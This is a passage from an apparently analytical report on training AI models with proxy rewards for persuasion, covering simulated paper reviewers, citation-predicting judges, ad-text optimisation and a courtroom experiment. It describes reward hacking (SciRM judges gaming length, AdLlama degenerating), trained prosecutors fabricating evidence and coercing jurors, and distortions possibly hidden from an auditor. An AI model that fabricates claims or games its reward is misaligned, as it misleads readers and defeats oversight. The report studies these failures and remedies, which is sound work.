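To check for reward hacking, Weng and colleagues also trained a second simulated reviewer, whose scores played no part in training the writer. It gave the writer's papers an average score of 5.29, compared with 5.36 from the first reviewer. Weng and colleagues describe the drop as 0.14 points, but that is the drop in the average lowest score. They conclude that the writer had gained genuine research ability rather than learned to exploit its reward.

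If the writer had exploited quirks peculiar to the first reviewer, the score would probably have fallen further with the second, which was unlikely to share them. But both reviewers started from the same base model, Mistral-Large-2, and the second learned from other human reviews of papers submitted to the same conference in the same year. They could easily share any bias that came from the base model or the human reviews, such as one toward confident claims, and neither could tell from the text that the results were invented.

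The check also lacks a baseline. Training on review scores had raised the average from 5.12 to 5.36, but the second reviewer did not score papers from the version of the writer before that training, so the check can't show how much of the gain a different judge would confirm. An average of 5.05 for those papers would confirm the whole gain, while 5.29 would confirm none of it.

A more independent judge would come from another family of models, be trained on different data and have access to the evidence behind the claims. The three human experts at least met the first two conditions, and their scores were much lower. Weng and colleagues accept that the writer might learn superficial patterns that the reviewer overvalues, and they suggest updating the reviewer along with the writer.

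### Revising papers towards a citation forecast

In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used citations to decide what an AI reviewer should look for. Their system, which Meta released in March 2026, searches for a rubric, or list of criteria, that predicts how many citations a paper will have twelve months after it becomes public. It then revises papers to raise their scores on that rubric.

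In the search, one language model proposes a rubric and another scores each paper from 0 to 10 on every item. A negative binomial regression model then learns to forecast citations from these scores. This type of model suits counts that are low for most papers and very high for a handful. The first language model revises the rubric, and the search continues for up to 200 steps, building on the rubrics that forecast best. The data covered 26,707 papers from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. Zhao and colleagues counted only "influential" citations, those that an automatic tool classified as engaging substantially with the cited paper.

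The best rubric's forecasts were wrong by 1.92 citations on average. Forecasts based on human review scores were wrong by nearly 5, hardly better than predicting the average for every paper, which was wrong by 5.3. The 5.3 is puzzling because the papers had 2.07 influential citations on average. Counts can't be negative, so the average error of that method can't be more than twice the average count, or 4.1. The test papers may have had more citations than the rest, or the figures may refer to different counts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

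The published rubric has 61 items. Some reward honest reporting of negative results and interpretation "free from overstatement". Others reward a compelling title, a memorable take-home message or the potential to change the direction of the field.

A language model revises a paper through a series of small edits intended to raise the paper's score on the rubric. The reviewing model scores each new version, and the search continues from the best version so far, for up to 120 rounds. APRES steers existing models through instructions and selection, without changing any language model's weights, so an author with access to such models could do much the same.

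However, the revision uses the plain average of the rubric scores, without the regression's weights, so it doesn't aim directly at the citation forecast. With 61 items, a paper whose score for reporting negative results fell from 10 to 0 would lose only 0.16 points from its average. Two extra points on each of five other items, such as the title and the take-home message, would make up the loss.

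The rewriting model's instructions are to improve "the writing, framing, and structure" and to leave the core data, findings and results alone. The spun back-pain abstract would arguably follow these instructions, because all its numbers are correct and only the framing has changed. Software prevented edits to tables, but Zhao and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the rest of the scientific content stayed the same.

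With OpenAI's o3 as the language model, revision raised the average rubric score of borderline papers by 3.33 points and that of papers human reviewers had already rated highly by 1.67 points. The same rubric guided the edits and measured the gains, so the gains are mainly evidence that the search could raise the score it was optimizing.

A comparison by human readers provides better evidence. People who had a relevant PhD or were working towards one compared 364 revised papers with the originals without knowing which was which. Three people judged each pair, and the majority preferred the revised version in 287 cases, or 79%. (The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 70.1% to 79.0%, but 287 out of 364 should give about 74% to 83%.) However, the annotators' instructions describe comparing excerpts, such as an abstract or an introduction, and someone who sees only an excerpt can't check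 its framing against the full results. The study did not measure whether the revised papers attracted more citations or left readers better informed.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that citations are a biased measure of impact. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

### Learning from pairs of cited papers

Tong, Li and colleagues used citations directly in training in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), first released in March 2026 and later revised. They used 2.1 million preprints to form 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same subfield and period. One paper in each pair had at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the more-cited paper's count.

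A language model called Scientific Judge learns to pick the more cited of two papers. It reads their titles, abstracts and publication dates, reasons in writing and answers. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and GRPO updates the model's weights using eight attempts at each pair. If six attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the pair provides no training signal.

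Training raised the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter judge from 69.7% to 82.7%, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The judge did about as well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended (83.1%), but worse on biology preprints (70.6%). It also identified the better-reviewed of two ICLR papers 88.5% of the time, though this was an easy test because the papers came from the top and bottom tenths by rating.

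A smaller version of the judge then supplied the reward for a second model, Scientific Thinker, which proposes research ideas. Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. It does this eight times, and the judge compares all 28 pairs of ideas. Each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins, and GRPO uses these rewards to update Scientific Thinker's weights. Because each idea is judged only against the other seven, eight poor ideas can produce as strong a training signal as eight good ones.

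To test the result, Tong and colleagues used three other language models to predict which ideas would attract more citations. In 81.5% of cases, the panel picked the 30-billion-parameter model's ideas after training over its ideas before training. No human judged the ideas, and no one carried them out.

Another experiment suggests that citation data contributed only part of this gain. When Tong and colleagues used rewards from an ordinary language model not trained on the citation pairs, the panel still preferred the new ideas 73.0% of the time. Equally good ideas would be preferred 50% of the time, so about three-quarters of the improvement came without the citation training. The ordinary model could already predict citations to some extent, which may explain some of that improvement. Language models may also rate similar ideas or prose highly, so that a model trained to score well with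 one scores well with the others.

### Ideas and their presentation

A paper may attract citations because of its idea or because of how its title and abstract present that idea, and a citation count can't distinguish the two. In Qiu and colleagues' data, papers with bolder abstracts were cited more, perhaps only because their authors worked on popular problems. A judge trained to predict citations will use any feature of the text that helps it predict them, whether or not that feature causes citations.

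This does no harm while the judge is used only for forecasting. But once the judge's scores become the reward, the writing model earns more by writing boldly about every problem. If boldness never caused the extra citations, the model's reward will rise without its papers becoming any more likely to be cited.

Wording is also easier to change than the quality of an idea. Suppose a judge's score is twice the quality of the idea plus the boldness of the wording. Eight abstracts that one model writes from the same paper might differ little in quality (standard deviation 0.2) and a lot in boldness (standard deviation 1). If the two vary independently, quality contributes (2 × 0.2)² = 0.16 to the variance of the scores and boldness contributes 1, which is 86% of the total. GRPO then mostly rewards wording, even though quality has twice the weight in the score. These numbers are invented, and the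 real ones could be very different.

Tong and colleagues tested some other explanations for the judge's accuracy. Training raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist and on pairs about similar topics, so the judge probably doesn't rely only on the author's reputation or the broad subject. But in both tests, the wording could still differ between the two papers in a pair. A more direct test would give the judge a bold and a restrained abstract of the same study. During training, a developer could also have one model rewrite all eight ideas in the same plain style before the judge compares them.

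Scientific Thinker's abstracts have another weakness as evidence of good ideas, because they describe studies that nobody has carried out, so the judge has to compare proposals without results. Unfashionable work can also receive fewer citations than it deserves, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first.

### Training a judge to follow written criteria

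A developer can avoid some of these problems by telling the judge exactly what to look for. In January 2026, Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych released SciRM, a judge trained to follow such instructions (*Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*). The training updates the judge's weights and doesn't involve a writing model.

SciRM takes a text, written criteria, a scoring scale and an example for each possible score, and outputs an explanation of its judgement and a score. Most of its training examples concern the related-work sections of papers or peer reviews. The criteria for related-work sections include whether sentences about earlier studies are consistent with those studies, and the criteria for peer reviews include whether the comments are specific enough for authors to act on.

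The reward is 1.5 if the judge's score matches the reference score. A wrong score that is still on the scale earns 0.5, a number outside the scale earns 0.25, and an answer without a properly marked score earns −0.5. In early experiments, models tried to exploit this reward by discussing only the scoring criteria. Some also kept writing until they reached the length limit. Şahinuç and colleagues therefore added a penalty for answers that are too short or too long, which reaches one point at the maximum length.

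A second stage trains the judge to reconsider. It sees its earlier reasoning without the score, rereads the criteria and decides again.

| First score | Final score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.5 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

The judge gets a larger reward for correcting a mistake than for being right both times. It can't raise its reward by making a mistake on purpose, because the first scores come from an earlier run.

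Şahinuç and colleagues report that both versions of SciRM judged the usefulness of peer reviews more accurately than the comparison models did. Both also outperformed those models on tasks that were not part of SciRM's training, such as deciding whether a revised paragraph followed the revision instructions.

For the back-pain trial, a developer could give a judge like this the criterion that an abstract must report the main outcome. The spun abstract would then fail for a stated reason that anyone could check. But the judge would also need to see the full results, because the spun abstract never mentions that pain was the main outcome. Even with written criteria, a writing model could learn to satisfy a criterion's wording while missing its purpose.

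### Stand-ins for persuasion

All of these systems reward proxies for persuasiveness, and none of them measures what readers believe before and after reading. CycleResearcher uses a simulated reviewer's score as its reward, which can rise without anyone believing the paper's claims. Scientific Thinker uses a model's forecast of attention. APRES rewards scores on a rubric chosen to forecast that attention, and SciRM is rewarded for agreeing with reference scores.

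Researchers have rewarded models for changing minds in simulated debates, and companies have trained models on clicks, but no one appears to have published a system that learns from measured belief shift in people reading scientific text. One likely reason is the number of readers required. By the earlier estimate, scoring one draft to within 0.2 points takes about 96 readers, so scoring three drafts for each of CycleResearcher's 4,152 reference lists would take about 1.2 million readings.

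A reward model could replace most of those readers, but it would first need a large set of scientific texts with measured effects on belief. The existing experiments are far too small to supply one. In the SPIIN trial, 300 clinicians read 60 versions of abstracts, with about five readers per version.

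## How companies optimise persuasive content

Companies that sell advertising record how millions of people respond to messages on their platforms every day, so they don't need to recruit readers for studies. The data cover behaviour, such as clicks, purchases and likes, which is only loosely connected to what people believe.

Companies' basic method is A/B testing. A company writes several versions of a message, shows each one to a random group of people and keeps the version that gets the most clicks or sales. The SPIIN trial was the same kind of experiment, but it measured clinicians' ratings instead of clicks. Some companies now also train a language model on the results, so that its first drafts resemble messages that did well in earlier tests.

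### One test of two headlines

Suppose a health website emails 20,000 subscribers about the back-pain trial. A random half get the headline "Trial finds no clear benefit from drug X for back pain", and the other half get "New drug X helps people with back pain sleep". If 300 people in the first group click and 360 in the second, the click rates are 3.0% and 3.6%.

A click rate p measured on n people has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.17 percentage points for the first headline and 0.19 for the second. The difference between them has a standard error of √(0.17² + 0.19²) = 0.25 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 0.6-point lead runs from 0.1 to 1.1. The second headline very probably earns more clicks, but the true relative increase could be from about 3% to more than a third. With only 1,000 people per headline, the same click rates would give an interval from −1.0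 to 2.2, which is too wide to show which headline is better.

The website would now keep the headline that leaves out the main outcome. People who read that headline may understand the trial's findings less well, but the website can't tell this from click counts.

Testing more versions makes the winner look better than it is. If 20 headlines all have a true click rate of 3.0% and a website shows each to 10,000 people, the best one will score about 3.3% on average by luck alone. The same thing probably happened with CycleResearcher's best-of-100 papers.

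Companies can also show more readers the better versions while a test is running. In Thompson sampling, a program draws a plausible click rate for each version, given the data so far, and shows the next reader the version with the highest draw. The program soon stops showing poor versions but still occasionally shows uncertain ones. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) combines this method with a language model that writes the versions. The model receives the original text, the best version so far and critiques based on past results, then writes five new alternatives. In a simulation with 30 versions, Thompson sampling eventually reached a higher open rate than the best human-written version, while showing all versions equally often kept the rate near its usual level. The simulation used predicted responses, so a live audience might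 behave differently.

### Ads trained on clicks

The most detailed public account of training on such data comes from Meta. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text, and the advertiser decides which to use.

Jiang and colleagues derived the reward from past tests in which advertisers had tried several human-written texts with the same image and target audience. They formed about 7 million pairs of these texts, marked the text with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) in each pair as preferred, and trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on the pairs. The model identified the preferred text in only about 57% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

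Some of those errors probably come from noise in the click data. Each text had at least 2,000 views. If two texts have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.2% and exactly 2,000 views each, the better one will get more clicks only about 64% of the time, so even a perfect judge would often seem wrong. A weak reward model can still be useful, because training averages over many comparisons.

Jiang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward, with penalties for long texts and for drifting too far from the starting model. After a certain point, the ads became repetitive or irrelevant even though the predicted reward kept rising, which is reward hacking. They chose a version of the model from before this happened, using a small set of human comparisons and a second reward model trained on different data.

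The live test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States, who created about 640,000 ad variations. About half of the advertisers, chosen at random, had access to AdLlama, while the rest had a model trained only to imitate selected ads. After adjusting for advertisers' past click rates and other differences, Jiang and colleagues estimate that AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.03). Their standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%. Without the adjustments, the rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a gain of 13%. AdLlama therefore probably increased clicks, but by an uncertain amount.

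Some of the gain may come from the number of ad variations rather than better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 19.9 variations on average, compared with 16.8 in the other group, and Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing ones more often. A larger selection could therefore raise clicks even if the average text were no better.

Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, did not report whether the ads were accurate. They also used clicks as their measure because purchases, which they describe as the real goal, are too rare to give a clear signal. An ad that attracted clicks by promising too much would have scored well even if the people who clicked bought nothing.

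Meta has since expanded its AI advertising tools. Its company post *2026* (2026) reports that its video generation tools had reached a combined annual revenue rate of $10 billion by the end of 2025. This company figure covers revenue linked to the tools, so it can't show how much of that revenue they caused. *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Meta was adding more tools for generating and testing ads.

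### Training on likes

An earlier paper, *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024), introduced PersuasionBench, a set of tests for how well a model can recognise and write popular posts. The Adobe researchers collected company tweets and looked for pairs from the same account, posted no more than 45 days apart, with similar content but very different numbers of likes. They found about 1.57 million pairs, including some for related tasks such as choosing an image.

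The researchers then trained a model with 13 billion parameters on the data. For companies absent from the training data, it identified the more popular tweet in 77% of pairs, compared with 55% for GPT-4 and 62% for GPT-4o with only ten examples. Training on this task evidently mattered more than model size.

The evidence that the small model also wrote better tweets is weaker. Its average rating for writing tasks was 80 points above GPT-4's on the Elo scale, which uses the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. That lead means winning about 61% of the time. But the judge was another 13-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained in much the same way, on data that included the test tweets. The small model may therefore have won partly because it had learned the same preferences as the judge.

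The pairs are also less controlled than an A/B test. Two similar tweets posted weeks apart may reach different people or coincide with different news, so something other than wording could explain the gap in likes. And people like a tweet for many reasons, including that they already agreed with it.

### Rewarding accuracy as well as sales

Newer systems at Baidu, the Chinese search company, include accuracy in the reward. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) rewarded an ad-writing model for the predicted chance that someone who sees an ad will click on it and then buy or sign up. They penalised factual errors, exaggerated claims and overused phrases. They report that purchases and sign-ups per ad view rose by 9.19% relative to Baidu's previous system.

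They first describe quality as a minimum that every ad must reach, but in training they make it one part of the reward, so an inaccurate ad can win if its predicted click rate is high enough. Suppose an ad earns 1 point for being accurate plus 20 times its predicted click rate. An accurate ad with a rate of 12% scores 1 + 2.4 = 3.4, while an inaccurate one with a rate of 18% scores 3.6 and wins. If the multiplier were 10, the accurate ad would win by 2.2 to 1.8. The weights therefore determine how many extra clicks can make up for a false claim.

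*Interactor* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Baidu system, in which a model drafts a description of an ad and two AI judges review it. One checks whether the description contains knowledge relevant to the user's search, and the other checks whether the advertiser's web page supports every detail. Each judge gives a pass or fail with reasons, and the model then revises the draft. The reward combines the two verdicts on the final version with its predicted click rate. Baidu has used the system since late May 2026, for more than 140,000 advertisers.

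Interactor scored 0.872 for faithfulness, compared with 0.726 for a version that wrote each description in a single attempt. Their predicted click rates were almost the same (12.3% and 12.4%). When Wei and colleagues withheld the judges' explanations and gave only the verdicts, faithfulness fell to 0.706, so the improvement seems to have depended on the explanations.

This is a good sign that descriptions can be accurate without reducing clicks, but here "accurate" means only that they match the advertiser's own page. One of Wei and colleagues' example searches is about whether black sesame can turn white hair black. If the advertiser claimed on its page that it could, a description that repeated the claim would pass the check. A system that checked an abstract only against its own paper would have the same weakness.

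### Press releases and sponsored papers

Like companies, universities promote their work. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* describes how they issue press releases to get their research into the news, and how journalists under time pressure often reuse the text without checking it thoroughly.

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the original papers and 668 news stories to find where exaggeration in health news begins. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the work with releases from 2014 and 2015. They report that the earlier study found exaggeration in the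 news was strongly associated with similar exaggeration in the press release, but exaggerated releases did not appear to attract more news coverage. The exaggerations included advice that went beyond the paper, causal claims, and conclusions about people from studies that didn't involve people.

If exaggeration brings no extra coverage, a press office has little to lose by avoiding it. But these findings are correlations and could hide an effect of exaggeration on coverage. Press officers may exaggerate most when a study is dull, in which case the exaggerated releases would have received even less coverage without it. Coverage is also a poor measure of harm, since spun news stories raised patients' belief in a treatment by about two points out of ten in experiments by Boutron, Haneef and colleagues.

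Press offices may be able to reduce causal overstatement without new rules. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that such claims became less common after researchers drew attention to them. A comparison over time can't prove that the research caused the drop.

Drug companies often fund trials of their own products and may hire professional medical writers to help write up the results. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions more often than studies with other funding. Wording may be one reason, but sponsors also influence which treatments the studies compare and which outcomes they measure.

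US regulations require prescription drug advertisements to balance information about benefits and risks fairly. European Union law requires drug advertising to present a medicine objectively, without exaggerating its properties. These rules apply to promotion, and a journal article reporting a trial doesn't normally count as an advertisement. The spun back-pain abstract could therefore appear in a journal without breaking them, although the company might face restrictions if it used copies to promote the drug. Medical journals mostly rely on asking authors to declare their funding, any paid writing help and their use of AI. These declarations give readers a reason to be careful but don't supply an outcome that is missing.

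There is little public evidence about how far companies use AI to optimise this material. In Meta's test, 716 of the 1,494 advertisers in healthcare, pharmaceuticals and biotechnology had access to AdLlama, a model trained on clicks. These advertisers were writing health advertisements, though not necessarily advertisements about research. No press office or medical-writing company appears to have published an account of training a model on clicks or sales.

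### Competing for simulated audiences

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win over an audience also makes it more misleading. They simulated three competitions in which models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the information provided.

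El and Zou had a model write two versions of a message for each product, candidate or story. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different biographies, who each read both versions and picked one. In the simpler of two training methods, El and Zou adjusted the model to make the majority's choice more likely. In the other, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each simulated person thought of the two versions. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 items per competition for training and another 1,024 for testing.

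Training with text feedback produced modest gains. Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of contests against the untrained model's, and its campaign speeches won 54.9%. Qwen's social media posts won 57.5%, but its sales pitches won only 50.5%.

A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked all the messages for misleading or harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

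| Competition and problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections: numbers not in the source | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Social media: numbers not in the source | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

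Nine of the ten rates rose. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing unsupported figures rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. For example, when a news story reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, the trained model wrote that 80 people had died. Fabrication is a better word for this than El and Zou's term, disinformation, because the model may only have learned that posts with definite numbers win. Llama's posts contained fewer unsupported figures after training.

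Other increases are less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The rate of deceptive marketing rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a relative increase of 14.0%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. El and Zou ran GPT-4o's check three times, and in two of the runs the rate was identical before and after training. For elections, the abstract combines one model's gain in votes with the other model's increases in unsupported numbers and populist language.

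### Whether real people would respond in the same way

El and Zou repeated the experiments with a second simulated audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Training still produced wins, which were slightly larger on average. Populist language and misrepresentation in sales rose again, by 19% and 18% respectively in relative terms. But unsupported numbers in campaign speeches did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 6%. The side effects therefore depend on the audience, even when the competition is the same.

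The first audience was also odd. Its biographies came from a collection of character profiles, and the published examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. GPT-4o-mini made the choice for every character, and El and Zou acknowledge that the model may favour text that matches its own style.

They also tested one trained model on real people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products, written by Llama before and after text-feedback training, and chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. The confidence interval is about 53% to 59% if all the answers are independent. But each product received about 19 answers, which probably resemble one another, and a correlation of 0.1 between answers about the same product would widen the interval to about 51% to 62%.

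The human test confirms that training made the pitches more appealing, but it didn't examine whether people preferred the misleading ones. It also used the model and competition in which misrepresentation had barely increased. Real customers can return a product or read reviews, and El and Zou suggest that such knowledge might lead them to penalise false claims. The simulated customers saw only the pitches. (Researchers have also trained models to win over simulated courts, with more direct measures of deception.)

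El and Zou instructed their models to be honest but did not reward honesty, whereas Baidu's Interactor rewarded consistency with a source. That may be why faithfulness improved with Interactor and often got worse in El and Zou's work, although the models, tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Optimising accurate health messages

The same methods could help accurate messages reach more people. Jiang and colleagues suggest using performance data to rewrite vaccination campaign material, though they haven't tried it. More persuasive messages can do good when the evidence already supports the action they encourage, such as getting a recommended vaccine.

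A clinic could write several vaccination reminders from the same checked facts, send them to random groups of patients and count how many in each group come in. Suppose 6,200 of 10,000 patients come after one reminder and 6,400 of another 10,000 come after a second. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 3.3, and the second reminder has probably led to about 200 more vaccinations.

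Checking the facts in each reminder would not be enough, because the second might have increased attendance by leaving out the side effects. The clinic could require every version to mention them, and could ask a sample of patients what they understood. If 70% of those who received the first reminder could name a common side effect, but only 40% of those who received the second, choosing by attendance alone would have favoured the less informative message. It would be safer to set a minimum level of understanding, then choose the reminder with the highest attendance among those that reach it.

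## What models learn when changing minds is rewarded

Clicks and clinic visits are indirect signs of what people believe. Several research teams have instead rewarded models directly for changing a listener's beliefs. The listener is usually another language model, because training needs thousands of reactions. None of this work uses scientific papers, but it shows what a model learns when its reward depends only on how much the listener's beliefs change, regardless of the method used.

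### A prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence

The most controlled experiment is in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to win convictions in historical trials. (A different team, whose first author is also called Wei, built Baidu's Interactor.) The 1,221 cases come from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913, and each has a fixed list of evidence. A small model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, plays the prosecutor and is supposed to take its facts from the list. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays a juror. In each of three rounds, the prosecutor argues, then the juror replies and reports its probability of convicting. A neutral juror starts at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1.

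The prosecutor's reward is

reward = final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score

The format score only rewards the model for laying out its reasoning and claims correctly, so nearly all the reward comes from belief shift. The researchers trained each prosecutor for 100 steps with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, and kept 100 cases for testing.

The fixed list makes it possible to count fabrications, because a checker only has to compare each claim with the list. In an open debate about space exploration, it would have to search widely to find out whether a statistic was invented. In one case, Francis Smith was accused of murdering Thomas Millwood in 1804, after weeks of rumours about a ghost in Hammersmith. The list mentioned the rumours and a relative's warning to Millwood about his white clothing. A claim that nobody had reported a phantom on the night itself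 counted as a fabrication because nothing on the list supported it, although it may have been true. A paper would do the same if it said "no serious side effects occurred" when its results never mention side effects. Wei and colleagues classify distortions of listed evidence separately, as misrepresentation, which is closer to spin.

After training, both prosecutors shifted stubborn jurors' beliefs by an average of 0.86, up from 0.49 for Qwen3-4B and 0.37 for Qwen3-8B. A juror who starts at 0.1 can move by 0.9 at most, so the trained prosecutors left hardly any doubt. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Wei and colleagues also checked for 11 strategies that they call misaligned, including misrepresentation, threats and impersonating an authority. The average number of these per case rose by more than 25%.

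After training, Qwen3-4B fabricated evidence in 73% of cases with a neutral juror and in nearly all cases with a stubborn one. Courtroom training also made both prosecutors fabricate substantially more in two settings they had not been trained on, and Qwen3-8B's count more than doubled. In one setting, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house (211 conversations), and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient (only 28 conversations).

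The same model played the juror, identified the strategies and counted the fabrications, so anything it tends to miss could affect both the reward and the audit. Some of what the prosecutors learned also seems specific to a simulated listener. For example, one of their coercive phrases was "I urge you to update your belief", which a human juror would probably find odd.

### Fabrications the model no longer recognises

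Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 conversations to find out which strategies were associated with large belief shifts, adjusting for the case, the prosecutor model and the prompt. Fabrication, misrepresentation and belief coercion had some of the strongest positive associations, but so did logical appeals and anchoring, which they class as acceptable. The prosecutor could therefore earn a high reward with honest arguments too, but it earned nothing extra for being honest.

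A prosecutor might fabricate because it has learned to lie or because it no longer notices that a claim has no support. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers extracted 100 fabricated claims from each model at three points in training and asked the model whether each claim about the case was accurate. They asked once with only the case and its evidence, and once in the middle of the original argument, with the judge demanding a truthful answer.

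Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise as false, so training seems to have made them cruder. But when the researchers gave different versions of the model the same claims, later versions accepted more of them as true. Errors were also more common in the middle of the argument. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrications come from hallucination, in which the model mistakes an unsupported claim for a supported one, rather than from deliberate deception.

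Every claim in this test was fabricated, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "true" would also seem worse at recognising fabrications. Adding real evidence to the test would distinguish this bias from a real loss of ability. Either way, asking a trained writing model to check its own draft would be a poor safeguard.

### Guidance, penalties and better detection

Wei and colleagues tried three kinds of remedy, all with stubborn jurors. The first was to tell the prosecutor which strategies were acceptable. Before any reinforcement learning, a prompt that defined all 42 strategies in their list reduced the number of misaligned strategies per case by 6% for Qwen3-4B and 14% for Qwen3-8B. Also training the models on 614 clean conversations increased the reductions to as much as 45%. But the misaligned strategies soon came back once reinforcement learning rewarded belief shift.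 The models sometimes listed the prohibited strategies correctly in their written reasoning just before using them.

The second remedy was to subtract 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy the auditing model found. An honest argument might move a stubborn juror from 0.1 to 0.6, while a fabricated one might move the same juror to 0.9.

| Argument | Belief shift | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
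| Honest | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fabricated | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The rewards are now equal, so training favours neither argument. A slightly larger penalty would favour the honest one, but the auditor also has to catch the fabrication. If it does so only 80% of the time, a penalty of 0.3 averages 0.24 and the fabricated argument earns 0.56. The penalty would have to exceed 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for the honest argument to earn more.

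The penalty also depends only on whether a strategy appears, so it is the same for six fabrications as for one. If six fabrications would move the juror to 0.95, the prosecutor's reward would be 0.85 − 0.3 = 0.55, so a prosecutor that has already fabricated once has an incentive to continue. Penalizing each fabrication separately would remove this incentive.

The table shows the results after 200 steps of training with the penalty. All four prosecutors had the prompt with strategy definitions, and two had first trained on clean conversations written by GPT-5.4-mini.

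| Prosecutor | Misaligned strategies | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with clean conversations | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Qwen3-8B with clean conversations | −60.5% | +48.5% |

Without the penalty, belief shift had risen by about 76% for Qwen3-4B and 132% for Qwen3-8B, although those runs used a simpler prompt. The penalty cut misaligned strategies by more than half but also removed much of the gain in persuasion. The effect of clean conversations had faded when they were used alone, but they helped when combined with the penalty, probably because they gave the prosecutor honest arguments to build on.

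Coercive strategies fell more than distortive ones such as fabrication and misrepresentation, perhaps partly because the penalty for fabrication applied only once, however many fabrications there were. The measured improvement could also be too large, because the same auditor imposed the penalties and counted the remaining misaligned strategies. A prosecutor that learned to hide its distortions from this auditor would have appeared more honest than it was.

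For the third remedy, the researchers trained the prosecutor to recognise fabricated evidence while it was also learning to persuade. Its accuracy at this became nearly perfect, but it used about as many misaligned strategies as before. Training with penalties had the opposite effect, reducing misaligned strategies without much improving recognition. A model can evidently know that a claim is unsupported and still make it if the reward is high enough. (A later section covers rewards that check claims against the evidence.)

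### Conversations with 77,000 people

Experiments with people provide weaker evidence about training but stronger evidence about persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments run with the UK government's AI Security Institute. A total of 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, usually for about nine minutes. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect of a conversation is the difference between their average rating afterwards and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

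To build a reward model, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a person's belief would change. A second model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the reward model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The reward was used only to select replies, not to update the second model's weights, much as APRES uses a rubric to choose between versions of a paper.

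This selection raised the persuasive effect of the open models by 2.32 percentage points on average. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. By comparison, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. Selection added only about 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike.

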